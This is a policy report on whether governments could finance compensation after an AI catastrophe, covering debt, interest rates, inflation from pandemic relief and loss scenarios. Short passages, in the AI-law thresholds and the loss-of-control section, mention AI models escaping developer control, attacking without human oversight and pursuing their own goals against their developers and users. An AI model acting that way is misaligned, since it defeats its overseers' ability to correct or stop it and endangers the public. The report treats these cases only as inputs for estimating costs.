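Angeletos and colleagues applied their model to $1.64 trillion of payments to American households under the CARES Act and the American Rescue Plan. Prices would have to rise by about 16% for inflation to cover the whole cost by eroding the debt that private American investors held. In the model, they rise by only 6% to 8%, largely because the payments also increase output, and the government collects about a third of the extra output in tax. The model assumes that taxes never rise in response and real interest rates stay fixed. A quicker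 response from Congress or the Federal Reserve would have reduced inflation.

In this model, inflation also moves wealth from richer households to poorer ones. Richer households lose the most because they own most of the bonds, while poorer households receive more relief relative to what they own. Poorer households also spend more of each extra dollar, so the burst of demand is larger at first and ends sooner.

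### Why Japan had so little inflation

Japan is the strongest evidence that heavy spending doesn't always raise prices quickly. Its extra spending was about three-quarters of America's as a share of GDP, yet it had almost no inflation in 2021. Switzerland had similarly low inflation from 2020 to 2023, at 1.2% a year, but its extra spending was only 7.7% of GDP.

Barro and Bianchi's formula suggests one reason Japan's inflation stayed low. Japan had so much debt, and so much of it was long-term, that one extra percentage point of inflation a year would reduce the debt's real value by about 21% of GDP, compared with less than 6% in the United States. Japan therefore needed only about a fifth as much extra inflation as the United States to pay for its spending. Because Japan's inflation was also low before the pandemic, their method predicts 1.6% a year for 2020 to 2023, close to the actual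 1.4%.

This depends partly on how one counts the debt. Japan's central bank held slightly more than half of it in 2023, and other public bodies held some of the rest. Subtracting the government's financial assets reduces the 2019 debt from 236% to 152% of GDP. The prediction would then be about 1.8%, still far below the predictions for the other large economies. Counting the central bank's deposits as government debt would raise the prediction again, because the deposits are much shorter-term than the bonds the bank bought with them.

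Japanese ministries' slow spending probably also helped keep inflation low, because the money reached the economy over a longer period than in the United States. None of these estimates can separate the effect of slow spending from the effect of Japan's large debt. Japan's experience shows that a government can spend over a tenth of GDP with little inflation, but a country with less debt or shorter-term bonds should not expect the same result.

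### What larger payouts might do to prices

The Hazell and Hobler column below shows each payout's share of GDP multiplied by 0.19, their multiplier. The other two columns use the longer-term results for the United States. Barro and Bianchi estimate that spending worth 1% of GDP adds about 0.13 percentage points to inflation each year, or about 0.5% to prices over four years. Dividing Angeletos and colleagues' result by the size of the household payments, nearly 8% of GDP, gives a price rise of 0.8% to 1.0% for each 1% of GDP over the whole inflationary episode.

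| Payout (% of GDP) | Rise in prices over two years, Hazell and Hobler | Over four years, Barro and Bianchi | Over the whole episode, Angeletos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 4–5% |
| 10 | 2% | 5% | 8–10% |
| 25 | 5% | 13% | 20–25% |
| 50 | 10% | 26% | 40–50% |

These figures are all on top of normal inflation. If normal inflation is 2% a year, the first column implies inflation of about 3% a year for two years after a payout of 10% of GDP, and about 7% a year after a payout of 50%. The larger payout would add about as much to American consumer prices as all causes together did in 2021 and 2022.

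The first column is the best starting point because only Hazell and Hobler isolate the effect of a single spending decision. Its figures are probably too low, since forecasts respond slowly to news and the effect continues after two years. Barro and Bianchi's figures may include inflation with other causes, and Angeletos and colleagues assume that the government pays households that spend quickly. People who received a million dollars for a death in the family would probably spend a smaller share of it in the first year than people who received a $1,200 cheque.

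The bottom two rows are much less reliable than the top two. Hazell and Hobler measured the reaction to news about deficits worth 2.1% of GDP. Applying their result to a payout 24 times larger, at 50% of GDP, means assuming that the last dollar raises prices no more than the first. But once businesses are producing as much as they can, extra demand mostly raises prices. The true figures could therefore be much higher, particularly if the catastrophe also destroyed productive capacity.

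A larger payout could also make investors doubt that taxes will repay it. A government could plausibly promise to repay 5% of GDP through taxes over twenty years. Fewer investors would believe the same promise about 50%, and the fiscal theory predicts that inflation would then cover more of the cost. Passing a tax increase together with the indemnity would make the promise more credible.

A given deficit could cause more or less inflation depending on central bank policy. One-year interest rates did not move after the Georgia election, because investors expected the Federal Reserve to keep its rate near zero. The multiplier of 0.19 therefore measures the effect of deficits when the central bank does not raise rates in response. After the experience of 2021, Sumner expects the Federal Reserve to raise rates if there is a similar stimulus. In the 1980s, American deficits grew sharply under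 President Reagan, yet tight monetary policy brought inflation down from over 10% to about 4%.

Higher interest rates would reduce the inflation but make the payout more expensive to finance. Kase, Melosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Perils of Narrowing Fiscal Spaces* that a central bank may respond more weakly to inflation when the government is heavily indebted, because each rate increase adds more to the government's interest bill. A government that already had large debts could therefore have more inflation than the multiplier suggests, even if investors still expected it to repay in full.

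## What has the debt cost, and how much room is left in 2026?

Governments borrowed most of the money they spent on pandemic relief, and they have not repaid it. When an old bond falls due, they sell a new one to pay it off. A government that had to compensate the victims of an AI catastrophe today would add to this debt and pay much higher interest than governments did in 2020.

The ratios below, from the IMF's April 2026 *Fiscal Monitor*, are the gross debt of all levels of government as a percentage of GDP.

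| | 2019 | Peak (2020) | Lowest since the peak | 2026 | Projection for 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 109 | 133 | 119 (2022) | 126 | 142 |
| United Kingdom | 85 | 105 | 98 (2022) | 104 | 103 |
| Japan | 206 | 229 | 204 (2026) | 204 | 193 |
| Germany | 59 | 68 | 62 (2024) | 65 | 74 |

Japan's 2019 figure is lower than the 236% that Barro and Bianchi used, because the IMF now counts bonds at face value and leaves out debt that one part of the government owes another. In October 2026 the IMF put the debt ratio at 126.8% for the United States and 199.4% for Japan, according to *Big economies, bigger bills* (Pereira, 2026).

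Gross debt also leaves out the bonds and loans that governments own. Subtracting these gives net debt of 134% of GDP in Japan, 99% in the United States, 96% in the United Kingdom and 49% in Germany. Japan's net debt is 14 percentage points lower than in 2019, while America's is 17 points higher.

The ratios fell after 2020 because GDP grew faster than debt. American GDP in dollars rose by more than a fifth between 2020 and 2022, partly because businesses reopened and partly because prices rose. If the debt had stayed the same, the ratio would have fallen from 133% to about 110%. Because of new deficits, it fell only to 119%, and it has been rising again since. Japan's ratio kept falling because its GDP grew strongly in yen while most of its debt still carried the low interest rates of earlier years.

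### The debt equation

Three things mainly determine how a debt ratio changes from one year to the next. Interest makes the debt larger, and growth makes the economy larger. The third is the *primary deficit*, which is the amount by which a government's spending, excluding interest, exceeds its revenue. In symbols:

change in ratio = d × (i − g) ÷ (1 + g) + p

Here d is last year's debt ratio, i is the average interest rate on the debt, g is the growth rate of GDP including inflation, and p is the primary deficit as a share of GDP. If the interest rate equals the growth rate and the government has no primary deficit, the debt ratio stays the same.

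The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for the US Congress, gives a worked example in *By the Numbers* (2026) using its own figures. CBO measures federal debt held by the public, which excludes state and local debt and the bonds that federal trust funds own, so its debt ratio is lower than the IMF's.

| Fiscal year 2026 | Value |
|---|---|
| Debt at the end of the previous year (d) | 99.4% of GDP |
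| Average interest rate (i): $1,039 billion on $30.2 trillion | 3.4% |
| Growth of GDP in dollars (g) | 5.1% |
| Primary deficit (p) | 2.6% of GDP |

The first part of the equation is 99.4 × (3.4% − 5.1%) ÷ 1.051, or −1.6 points. Adding the primary deficit of 2.6 points gives a rise of 1.0 point. CBO expects a rise of 1.2 points, to 100.6%. The remaining 0.2 points come from about $70 billion that the Treasury borrows for purposes outside the deficit, such as making loans.

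In 2026, growth still offsets more than half of the primary deficit, but this offset is temporary. CBO's projections imply that GDP in dollars will grow by about 3.8% a year between 2027 and 2036, and that the average interest rate will reach about 4% by 2036. If the Treasury had to pay 5% on all its debt and GDP grew by 3.8%, the first part of the equation would change from −1.6 to +1.1 points. With the same primary deficit, the ratio would rise by 3.7 points a year.

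To stop that rise, Congress would have to turn a primary deficit of 2.6% of GDP into a surplus of just over 1%. Rodrigo Valdés, the head of the IMF's fiscal department, told Xinhua that higher interest rates require "a bigger primary result, just to stabilize debt" (*IMF official highlights mounting global fiscal challenges*, 2026). IMF staff had already concluded in February that the United States needed tax increases or spending cuts worth about 4% of GDP to bring its debt ratio down (EconoTimes, *IMF Staff Urges U.S. Fiscal Changes Equal to 4% of GDP*, 2026).

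Unlike a permanent deficit, a single large payout raises p for only a year or two, but it leaves d higher afterwards. Suppose the United States again paid out 22% of GDP, as it did in the pandemic. If the interest rate stayed 1.2 percentage points above the growth rate, the government would need tax increases or spending cuts of about 0.25% of GDP a year to keep the extra debt from growing relative to the economy. If the interest rate stayed below the growth rate, the extra debt would shrink relative to the economy without any tax increase. The long-term burden therefore depends heavily on the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate, which nobody can forecast well.

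### What governments now pay in interest

Interest on the $4.65 trillion that GAO counts as American pandemic relief comes to about $47 billion a year at a rate of 1%, or about 5% of the defence budget. At 4.5%, it comes to about $209 billion, or almost a quarter of that budget. The Treasury kept the low rates of 2020 only briefly, because it had raised so much of the money through bills that it had to replace within months.

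Long-term rates rose sharply during 2026. The yield on the ten-year Treasury note, which had fallen to 0.55% in March 2020, reached 5.31% on 5 October, its highest level in over two decades. It was still 4.95% on 3 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Treasury Yields Ease as 10-Year Rate Stands at 4.9167%*, 2026). The 30-year yield was 5.48% on 13 November, up from 4.63% in late February (Morningstar, *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week*, 2026). In Japan, the ten-year yield reached 3.12% in October, the highest since 1996, and the 30-year yield set a record of 4.235%.

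*Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes* (Dabla-Norris and Valdes, 2026) attributes the rise in rich countries' government bond yields to an oil price shock, persistent inflation, strong demand for investment and expectations of faster growth from AI, as well as to government debt. If an AI catastrophe ended the boom in AI investment, companies would borrow less and yields might fall. But tax revenue and growth would probably fall too, which would make the debt harder to service.

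| | Latest annual interest bill | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal, net) | $1.04 trillion, fiscal 2026 | close to 19% of federal revenue |
| United Kingdom (net) | £124 billion, 2026–27 | about a third of welfare spending |
| Japan (central government) | about ¥13 trillion, fiscal 2026 budget | budgeted at an assumed interest rate of 3.0% |

The British figure is a forecast by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official fiscal forecaster, and the Japanese one comes from the Finance Ministry's budget. The House Budget Committee (2026) notes that the American bill is larger than the defence budget and that CBO projects it will stay larger throughout the next decade. CBO expects the bill to reach $2.1 trillion, or 4.6% of GDP, in 2036.

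That projection is probably too low. CBO assumed in February that the ten-year yield would average 4.1% in 2026 and 4.4% from 2031 (CRFB's *CBO’s February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026)), and investors have since demanded much more. An extra half a percentage point of interest on the whole federal debt costs about $160 billion a year. The IMF's forecasts have also risen. In April it expected American interest payments to approach 5% of GDP by 2031, and by October Dabla-Norris and Valdes put the figure at 5.7%, compared with 2.8% before the pandemic. These percentages are higher than CBO's because the IMF includes state and local governments and does not subtract the interest governments receive.

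Higher yields raise a government's interest costs gradually, because it pays the new rate only on new debt and on old debt that it replaces. Japan's bonds have about 9.5 years left on average, so its costs will rise slowly. The United States has become more exposed to higher rates because it has added nearly $5 trillion of debt in Treasury bills since the pandemic, all of which it has to replace within a year.

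The government would fund an AI payout entirely with new debt, so it would pay the current interest rate from the start. Paying out 22% of GDP in 2026 would mean borrowing about $7 trillion. At 5%, the interest would be $350 billion a year, which would add a third to the interest the federal government already pays. Covering the added interest would take about 6% more revenue.

### How quantitative easing shortened the debt

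When central banks bought government bonds in 2020 and 2021, they replaced much fixed-rate government debt with reserves, on which the state pays a short-term interest rate. In the United Kingdom, that rate is Bank Rate, which the Bank of England sets.

Suppose the Bank bought a £100 gilt that pays 1% a year. Bank Rate was 0.1% for most of 2020 and 2021, so the Bank received £1 and paid out 10p. By August 2023 it had raised Bank Rate to 5.25% to fight inflation, so it paid out £5.25 while still receiving £1. On the £875 billion of gilts the Bank held at the peak, each extra percentage point of Bank Rate cost almost £9 billion a year. The Bank also loses money when it sells gilts, because higher yields have reduced their price below what it paid.

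The Treasury bears these losses under an indemnity it gave the Bank in 2009, when the purchases began. It promised to cover any loss on them and to keep any profit. The Bank sent the Treasury about £124 billion between 2013 and 2022. The payments then reversed, and by the end of 2025 the Treasury had paid the Bank more than £80 billion. The OBR has estimated the net loss over the life of the scheme at more than £100 billion. The indemnity cost the Treasury nothing for over a decade, and the payments to the Bank began when higher interest rates were already straining the budget.

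These losses overstate what the purchases cost the public. By lowering yields in 2020, the Bank reduced what the government paid on the bonds it was then selling, and the scheme's accounts leave out this saving. But if private investors had bought and kept long-term gilts, they would have borne the loss when rates rose, instead of the public.

The Federal Reserve had similar losses, of more than $200 billion, but the US Treasury does not reimburse it. Instead, the Fed stops sending its profits to the Treasury until it has made up the loss. The Fed sent the Treasury over $100 billion in 2021, so the federal budget lost a substantial source of income. Japan has the largest exposure of the three relative to its economy, since its central bank still owns about 48% of the government's bonds.

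A government that relied on its central bank to finance compensation would take the same risk. It would borrow cheaply at first, but its interest bill would jump if the central bank later had to raise rates, which is likely if the payout caused inflation.

### The British gilt crisis of September 2022

On 23 September 2022 the new British chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts that would cost about £45 billion a year, or a little under 2% of GDP, without saying how he would pay for them. The government was also about to spend an estimated £60 billion on six months of help with energy bills. Kwarteng published no forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility alongside the plans. The day before, the Bank of England had said it would reduce its gilt holdings by £80 billion over the following year, so investors had to expect more gilts from both the government and the Bank.

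Between 22 September and the morning of 28 September 2022, the yield on 30-year gilts rose from about 3.8% to above 5%, and the pound fell to a record low against the dollar. On the 28th, the Bank of England offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-term gilts a day until 14 October, and the 30-year yield fell by about a percentage point within hours. The Bank later raised the daily limit and added inflation-linked gilts. It bought £19.3 billion in total, less than a tenth of what it had bought in 2020, and had sold all of it at a profit by January 2023.

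Yields had risen so fast largely because many British pension funds, which owe fixed pensions for decades, had borrowed money to buy more long-term gilts. Suppose a fund bought £100 million of gilts with £30 million of its own money and £70 million of borrowed money. If the 30-year yield rises by just over one percentage point, those gilts lose about a fifth of their value. The fund's stake falls from £30 million to about £10 million, and its lenders demand more cash or collateral. Funds sold gilts to raise the cash, which pushed prices down further and led to more demands.

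Bank of England economists later attributed at least half of the fall in gilt prices to this forced selling. That leaves a considerable part of the fall to be explained by the government's and the Bank's plans, which also started the selling. The government reversed most of the tax cuts on 17 October, three days after Kwarteng lost his job, and yields fell again.

The level of debt explains little of this. British gross debt was 98% of GDP in 2022, below its level in 2020, when the government borrowed far more at very low rates. Debt is now 104% of GDP. The IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* records a ten-year gilt yield of 4.83% on 1 April 2026, higher than at any point in the 2022 crisis, yet the Bank of England did not need to intervene. Investors and pension funds had years to adjust to this rise, compared with days in September 2022.

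The crisis suggests that a government funding an AI payout could lose access to normal borrowing well before it reached any limit on its total debt. A sudden announcement of very large borrowing could cause trouble if investors using borrowed money held many of its bonds. Hedge funds were among the sellers of US Treasuries in 2020, and the IMF notes that hedge funds, mutual funds and other private American investors have absorbed almost $5 trillion of federal debt since 2022. A central bank can stop such a panic, as happened in both cases. But in 2022 the Bank of England was raising interest rates to reduce inflation while buying bonds to rescue the market, and it could do both only because the purchases were small and brief.

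### Estimates of how much more governments could borrow

Economists have no agreed way to measure how much more a state could borrow. One method compares a government's actual primary balance (the primary deficit with its sign reversed) with the balance that would keep its debt ratio steady. The IMF calls the difference the *fiscal gap*, and a positive gap means the debt ratio is falling. For the world, the gap averaged 1.2% of GDP in 2014–19, and the IMF estimates 0.1% for 2024–29. Dabla-Norris and Valdes are gloomier about 2026 alone. They put the world's primary deficit at 3.3% of GDP and calculate that governments would have to cut it to about 2.6% to stabilise debt this year, and make a further cut of similar size in later years.

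The fiscal gap measures the direction in which debt is moving, and is a poor guide to how much a country could borrow in an emergency. Japan, with a gap of 4%, looks healthier than Germany, with −1.5%. But Germany's gap is negative because it relaxed its constitutional limit on borrowing to spend more on infrastructure and defence, and its debt is so low that it could borrow another 39% of GDP before matching the British ratio. Japan's gap also makes its finances look better than they are, because the IMF expects the benefits of inflation and old low-interest bonds to fade after 2031.

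A second method estimates the debt ceiling from governments' past behaviour. In 2010 Jonathan Ostry, Atish Ghosh and colleagues at the IMF examined how far rich countries had raised taxes or cut spending as their debts grew. Governments usually did more as debt rose, but only up to a point. Beyond it, interest adds to the debt faster than politicians are willing to offset it, and lenders withdraw. The IMF team estimated ceilings of roughly 150% to 260% of GDP, depending on the country. Japan was among the countries with the least room left, yet it has kept borrowing in the sixteen years since. Either its ceiling was much higher than its past behaviour suggested, or a central bank and domestic savers can hold off a crisis for a long time by continuing to buy government debt.

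The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, instead based its estimate on how investors would behave. In 2023 it estimated that US federal debt held by the public could not exceed about 200% of GDP, because beyond that no plausible tax increase or spending cut would keep the government from defaulting, either openly or through inflation. The group thought Japan's higher ratio was no guide for the US, because Japanese households save more. The 200% limit assumes investors trust the government to fix its finances eventually, and it would be lower if they lost that trust.

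Debt is 101% of GDP in 2026, so the Penn Wharton estimate leaves room to borrow about another 100% of GDP. Existing plans will use much of that room. CBO (2026) projects debt of 120% of GDP in 2036, above the record of 106% set after the Second World War. American Action Forum's *CBO Projects Troubling Long-Term Budget Outlook* gives CBO's projection for 2056 as 175%.

| Federal debt held by the public (% of GDP) | On CBO's projections | After a further payout of 22% of GDP in 2026 | Room below 200% after the payout |
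|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 101 | 123 | 77 |
| 2036 | 120 | 142 | 58 |
| 2056 | 175 | 197 | 3 |

The third column adds 22 points, which assumes that economic growth offsets the interest on the extra debt. If interest rates exceeded the growth rate, the totals would be higher. The United States could probably still finance one more payout of the pandemic's size without reaching the limit soon. It could do so in 2056 only if Congress had first raised taxes or cut spending. CBO's projections also assume that Congress will not borrow heavily for other wars, recessions or epidemics.

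The IMF tries to allow for such events by estimating *debt-at-risk*, the level that debt would reach in a bad scenario a few years ahead. For the world, this is near 117% of GDP (IMF), compared with actual debt of about 95% today. The measure estimates how far debt might rise, but not how much debt lenders would accept.

Much of the disagreement is about future interest rates. In 2019 Olivier Blanchard pointed out that American interest rates had usually been below the growth rate, so governments could often let old debt shrink relative to the economy without raising taxes. The IMF finds that interest rates are still below growth for the world on average, though by a narrow margin. People who expect rates to fall back towards their pre-pandemic level see much more room to borrow than people who expect 5% to last.

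Economists also disagree about politics. The United States collects less tax relative to GDP than most rich countries, so in principle it could raise a lot more, but Congress has rarely wanted to. Brookings' *An update on the federal budget outlook* notes that the country has large primary deficits even in forecasts that assume nearly full employment, when tax revenue should be strong. British politicians have raised taxes more readily but face growing costs. In July 2026, the OBR projected that spending before interest would rise from 40% of GDP in 2030–31 to 49% in 2075–76 (Wise, 2026, *UK debt will grow "explosively" if not addressed by governments*). How much a government could borrow for an AI payout depends on whether lenders believe future politicians will raise taxes or cut other spending to cover it.

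Poorer states have lost fiscal room since 2020. In low-income countries, interest payments take up more than 15% of tax revenue, up from about 9% in the 2010s. Kenya's debt has risen from 59% to 72% of GDP.

### Does the dollar give the United States more room?

Central banks and companies around the world hold dollar reserves, much of them in Treasuries because those are easy to sell. This demand lets the US government borrow at a lower rate than it otherwise could, and the difference is called the *safety premium*. A larger safety premium would allow the United States to carry more debt than a country with the same tax revenue and a less widely used currency.

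Some recent evidence supports this view. The United States has a general government deficit of 7% to 8% of GDP, which the IMF calls unprecedented for a peacetime economy near full capacity. It still sells all the debt it wants to. When war in the Middle East unsettled markets in early 2026, the dollar rose, as it usually does in a crisis. American investors also own about 71% of the debt held by the public, so the Treasury doesn't depend mainly on foreign lenders.

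But investors have sometimes treated Treasuries as risky. In April 2025, after President Trump announced steep tariffs, they sold both Treasuries and dollars, which they would normally have bought after such a shock. The 30-year yield rose more in one week than in any later week up to at least mid-November 2026. The IMF's *Fiscal Policy under Pressure* (2026) describes how the safety premium on Treasuries has eroded. Dabla-Norris and Valdes add that long-term American interest rates now respond more to projected government debt than they used to.

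The main evidence against the dollar's advantage is that the United States pays higher interest rates than it did before the pandemic, though oil prices and inflation explain part of the increase. It can still borrow more than other countries. A payout after an AI catastrophe would test that advantage in a way that borrowing in 2020 did not, particularly if the disaster had started in the United States or damaged its financial system. The government would then badly need buyers for its debt, but foreign investors might sell Treasuries instead, as they did in April 2025.

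According to Pereira, the IMF estimates that when extra Treasury borrowing raises American yields by one percentage point, borrowing costs elsewhere rise by 0.8 to 0.9 points. If the United States borrowed heavily to compensate its own citizens, every other affected country would pay more to do the same.

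## How large could the losses from an AI catastrophe be?

The United States could probably finance one more payout of about 22% of GDP, or $7 trillion in today's economy. The losses from an AI catastrophe could be anywhere from $1 billion, the threshold at which several American states call an accident catastrophic, to more than the country produces in a year. Much of this range depends on what people count as a loss.

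### Three kinds of loss

A single loss estimate can combine three kinds of loss. The first is damaged property and lost income, which owners can document with invoices and accounts. The second is deaths and injuries, which have no market price, so courts and regulators have to choose a value for them. The third is the output the economy lost because of the disaster, including lost sales at businesses far from the damage.

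Trout and colleagues estimate that the attacks of 11 September 2001 caused about $150 billion in losses, in 2026 dollars. Destroyed property accounts for $42 billion of that and deaths for $14 billion. The remaining $94 billion came mostly from frightened consumers spending less. Insurers also stopped covering terrorism, which grounded airlines and halted construction projects because their lenders required that cover.

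Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could in the worst case erase several trillion dollars of GDP. Indirect losses would then be far larger relative to the direct damage than in 2001, when they were less than twice as large. The warning has some basis, because investment in AI has driven much of America's recent growth and could stop suddenly if people lost confidence in the technology. But Trout and colleagues have not modelled such a disaster, and they write that AI catastrophes still need detailed study.

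A damages claim normally covers property damage, personal injury and part of the loss from a death, but very little of the lost output. In the standard English example, *Spartan Steel v Martin* (Court of Appeal, 1972), workmen cut a cable and left Spartan Steel's factory without power for about 14 hours. The company recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal. It recovered nothing for the four further batches it could have melted during the outage, because that loss did not result from damage to its property. American courts mostly apply a similar rule.

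Legislators can change this. Under the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a hotel can claim for the business it loses to an oil spill even if no oil reaches its land. A law that indemnified AI developers could extend their liability in the same way, which would make the indemnity far more expensive. Without such a change, victims of an event like the September 11 attacks could claim for little more than the $56 billion in losses from deaths and property damage, or 37% of the total.

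### Thresholds in AI laws

California set the lowest step on the scale in September 2025, when it enacted SB 53, a safety law for developers of the most capable AI models. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, has the definition. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The model must also have done one of three things:

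- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

Two more states have since adopted almost the same threshold. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Illinois legislators sent SB 315 to the governor in June, and it was law by October (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls its definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The AI developer Anthropic has drafted a federal bill with the same figures, which would let a judge block the release of a model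 that posed a risk of this size (TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026)).

Legislators chose these figures to decide which risks developers must assess and report, so they are a poor guide to compensation. In Illinois, a developer that breaks the rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and victims gain no new right to sue. The $1 billion threshold is also tiny relative to the federal budget, since the government spends that much in a little over an hour.

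The threshold also leaves out most lost output. California defines property to include intangible property, which might cover stolen money or destroyed data but probably doesn't cover sales a shop loses because its customers can't pay by card.

Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would have exempted some AI developers from liability for "critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. A developer would be exempt if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* entry. Under a law like this, a government indemnity could pay most victims nothing, because the developer would have no liability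 to them for the indemnity to cover.

### Attacks on power and payments

The best-known estimates of larger losses come from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, which models disasters with the Centre for Risk Studies at the University of Cambridge. An attacker could use AI to carry out several of its scenarios, though none involves AI specifically.

*Business blackout* (Lloyd's, 2015) describes a hypothetical attack in which hackers physically damage 50 of the nearly 700 generators that supply the north-eastern United States, and 93 million people lose power. The American economy loses $243 billion (1.3% of GDP in 2015), or more than $1 trillion (over 5%) in the most extreme version. A loss of $243 billion today would be nearly 6% of GDP in the United Kingdom or Japan, though a blackout in either country would affect fewer people.

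The losses build up over five years, and the modellers judged the attack to be within the once-in-200-years range that insurers should prepare for (Lincoln Daily News' *Cyber attack on U.S. power grid could cost economy $1 trillion*). Canadian Underwriter's *Cyber attack on U.S. power grid reveals potentially catastrophic impact* (2015) lists damaged equipment, lost sales at electricity companies and other businesses, and losses along supply chains as parts of the total. More people die in the scenario as health and safety systems fail, but the list does not include the value of their lives.

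Insurers would pay $21.4 billion of the $243 billion, or 9%, and about 7% in the extreme version. This suggests that people could document and claim only a small part of the loss. The share is a rough guide because some owners have no insurance and some policies cover lost income that a court would not award.

Lloyd's (2023) modelled a more far-reaching scenario, in which a cyberattack on a major payments system disrupts business around the world. The attack reduces world output over the next five years by $2.2 trillion at the lowest of three severity levels and $16 trillion at the highest. The probability-weighted average loss is $3.5 trillion, including $1.1 trillion in the United States, $962 billion in Europe and $200 billion in Japan.

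| Severity | World loss over five years | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% |
| Severe | about $9 trillion (implied by the average) | 0.50% |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% |

It is unclear whether Lloyd's probabilities cover one year or five. Lloyd's describes them as the chance of an attack in the next five years, but also calls the major version a 1-in-30-year event, which would have a chance of about 3.3% in one year and about 16% in five. Lloyd's expected loss of $140 billion, which is the average loss multiplied by the combined probability, could therefore mean $140 billion a year, or $140 billion over five years, which is $28 billion a year.

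Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost* acknowledges that there are few precedents for estimating the cost or likelihood of large cyberattacks. It also suggests that this attack is unlikely, because most payments companies run their own software and share few components. An attack would have to be extremely sophisticated to spread through the whole payments system.

That reason has become weaker since 2023. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Trout and colleagues say can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. If AI makes sophisticated attacks easier to carry out, the old probabilities are too low, but nobody can say by how much because defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. The size of the loss may be a better guide than the odds, since it depends mainly on how long payments are disrupted.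 Lloyd's expects a full recovery by the third year.

### Pandemics and loss of control

A pandemic could cost several times as much. Lloyd's (2024) put the worldwide loss at between $7.3 trillion and $41.7 trillion over five years, with a weighted average of $13.6 trillion. That average is close to the $13.8 trillion of output that the IMF, in January 2022, expected COVID-19 to cost the world by the end of 2024. The modellers used data from COVID-19, so the match doesn't independently confirm their estimate.

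Lloyd's divides the loss by five years of world GDP, which gives a range of 1.1% to 6.4%. Pandemic relief is measured against a single year's GDP, and on that basis the range is roughly 6% to 32%.

These figures probably understate the damage someone could do with AI help. Lloyd's *The economic impact* explains that the modellers studied past outbreaks and the places where diseases have passed from animals to people. A natural virus starts in one place, but an attacker could release one in several cities at once or choose one that resists existing vaccines. Past outbreaks can't be used to estimate how likely such an attack is, and losses could exceed the $41.7 trillion figure.

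There is even less evidence about the cost of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of its developers and users and they cannot stop it. Trout and colleagues mention systems that pursue their own goals and large numbers of AI agents whose failures trigger one another, but they don't estimate the cost of either. As a rough illustration, if people had to shut down so many computer systems that output was 10% lower for five years, the loss would be half a year's GDP, or about $16 trillion in the United States.

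The table shows these losses relative to GDP. For each Lloyd's scenario, it uses GDP in the year of the scenario. For the legal threshold, it uses 2026 GDP, which is about $32 trillion for the United States, $4.2 trillion for the United Kingdom and $4.4 trillion for Japan.

| Loss | United States (% of one year's GDP) | United Kingdom (%) | Japan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage of $1 billion, the threshold in state laws | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
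| Attack on the US power grid | 1.3 to over 5 | not modelled | not modelled |
| Attack on payments, average | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Attack on payments, extreme | 18 | 15 | 22 |
| Pandemic, average | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pandemic, extreme | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Loss of control, if output were 10% lower for five years | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Lloyd's summaries of these scenarios give losses for only some countries. For the others, the table uses the world average, except for the US pandemic loss, which uses the North American average. The extreme rows scale each country's loss in proportion to the world total. These assumptions could introduce errors of a few percentage points, but the scenarios themselves could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Every row except the legal threshold omits the value of the lives lost.

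### Putting a value on deaths

American regulators use the *value of a statistical life* to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They derive it from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to reduce a small risk. Suppose each of 10,000 workers accepts $1,370 less pay for a job where the chance of a fatal accident is lower by 1 in 10,000. On average, one fewer of them dies, and together they give up $13.7 million, which was the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life for 2024.

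Courts and compensation funds pay much less, because they mostly leave out what life was worth to the person who died. In most American states, a wrongful death claim covers only what the survivors have lost, such as the dead person's earnings and company. The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund paid families an average of about $2.1 million for each of 2,880 deaths, or $3.5 million in 2024 prices. The fund's overall average, which includes awards for injuries, was almost $1.3 million. Families received between $250,000 and $7.1 million, mainly because the victims' salaries varied widely. The federal programme for people harmed by routine vaccines pays $250,000 for any death, a sum that Congress set in 1986 and has never raised.

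| Deaths | At the value of a statistical life ($13.7 million) | At the average September 11 award ($3.5 million) | At the vaccine programme's rate ($250,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $137 billion | $35 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 1 million | $13.7 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $250 billion |
| 10 million | $137 trillion | $35 trillion | $2.5 trillion |

One million deaths would cost 43% of American GDP at the regulators' value, 11% at the September 11 rate and less than 1% at the vaccine rate. At the September 11 rate, they would cost around 80% of GDP in the United Kingdom or Japan. The regulators' value is 55 times the vaccine rate, so how a legislature writes the compensation rules could affect the budget more than whether a disaster kills one million people or ten million.

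One million deaths is slightly below the American toll from COVID-19. Ten million would be about 3% of the US population, more than four times the share that died in the 1918 influenza pandemic. By the same arithmetic, the 50 deaths in California's law amount to a loss of about $700 million, which is similar to the law's threshold for monetary damage.

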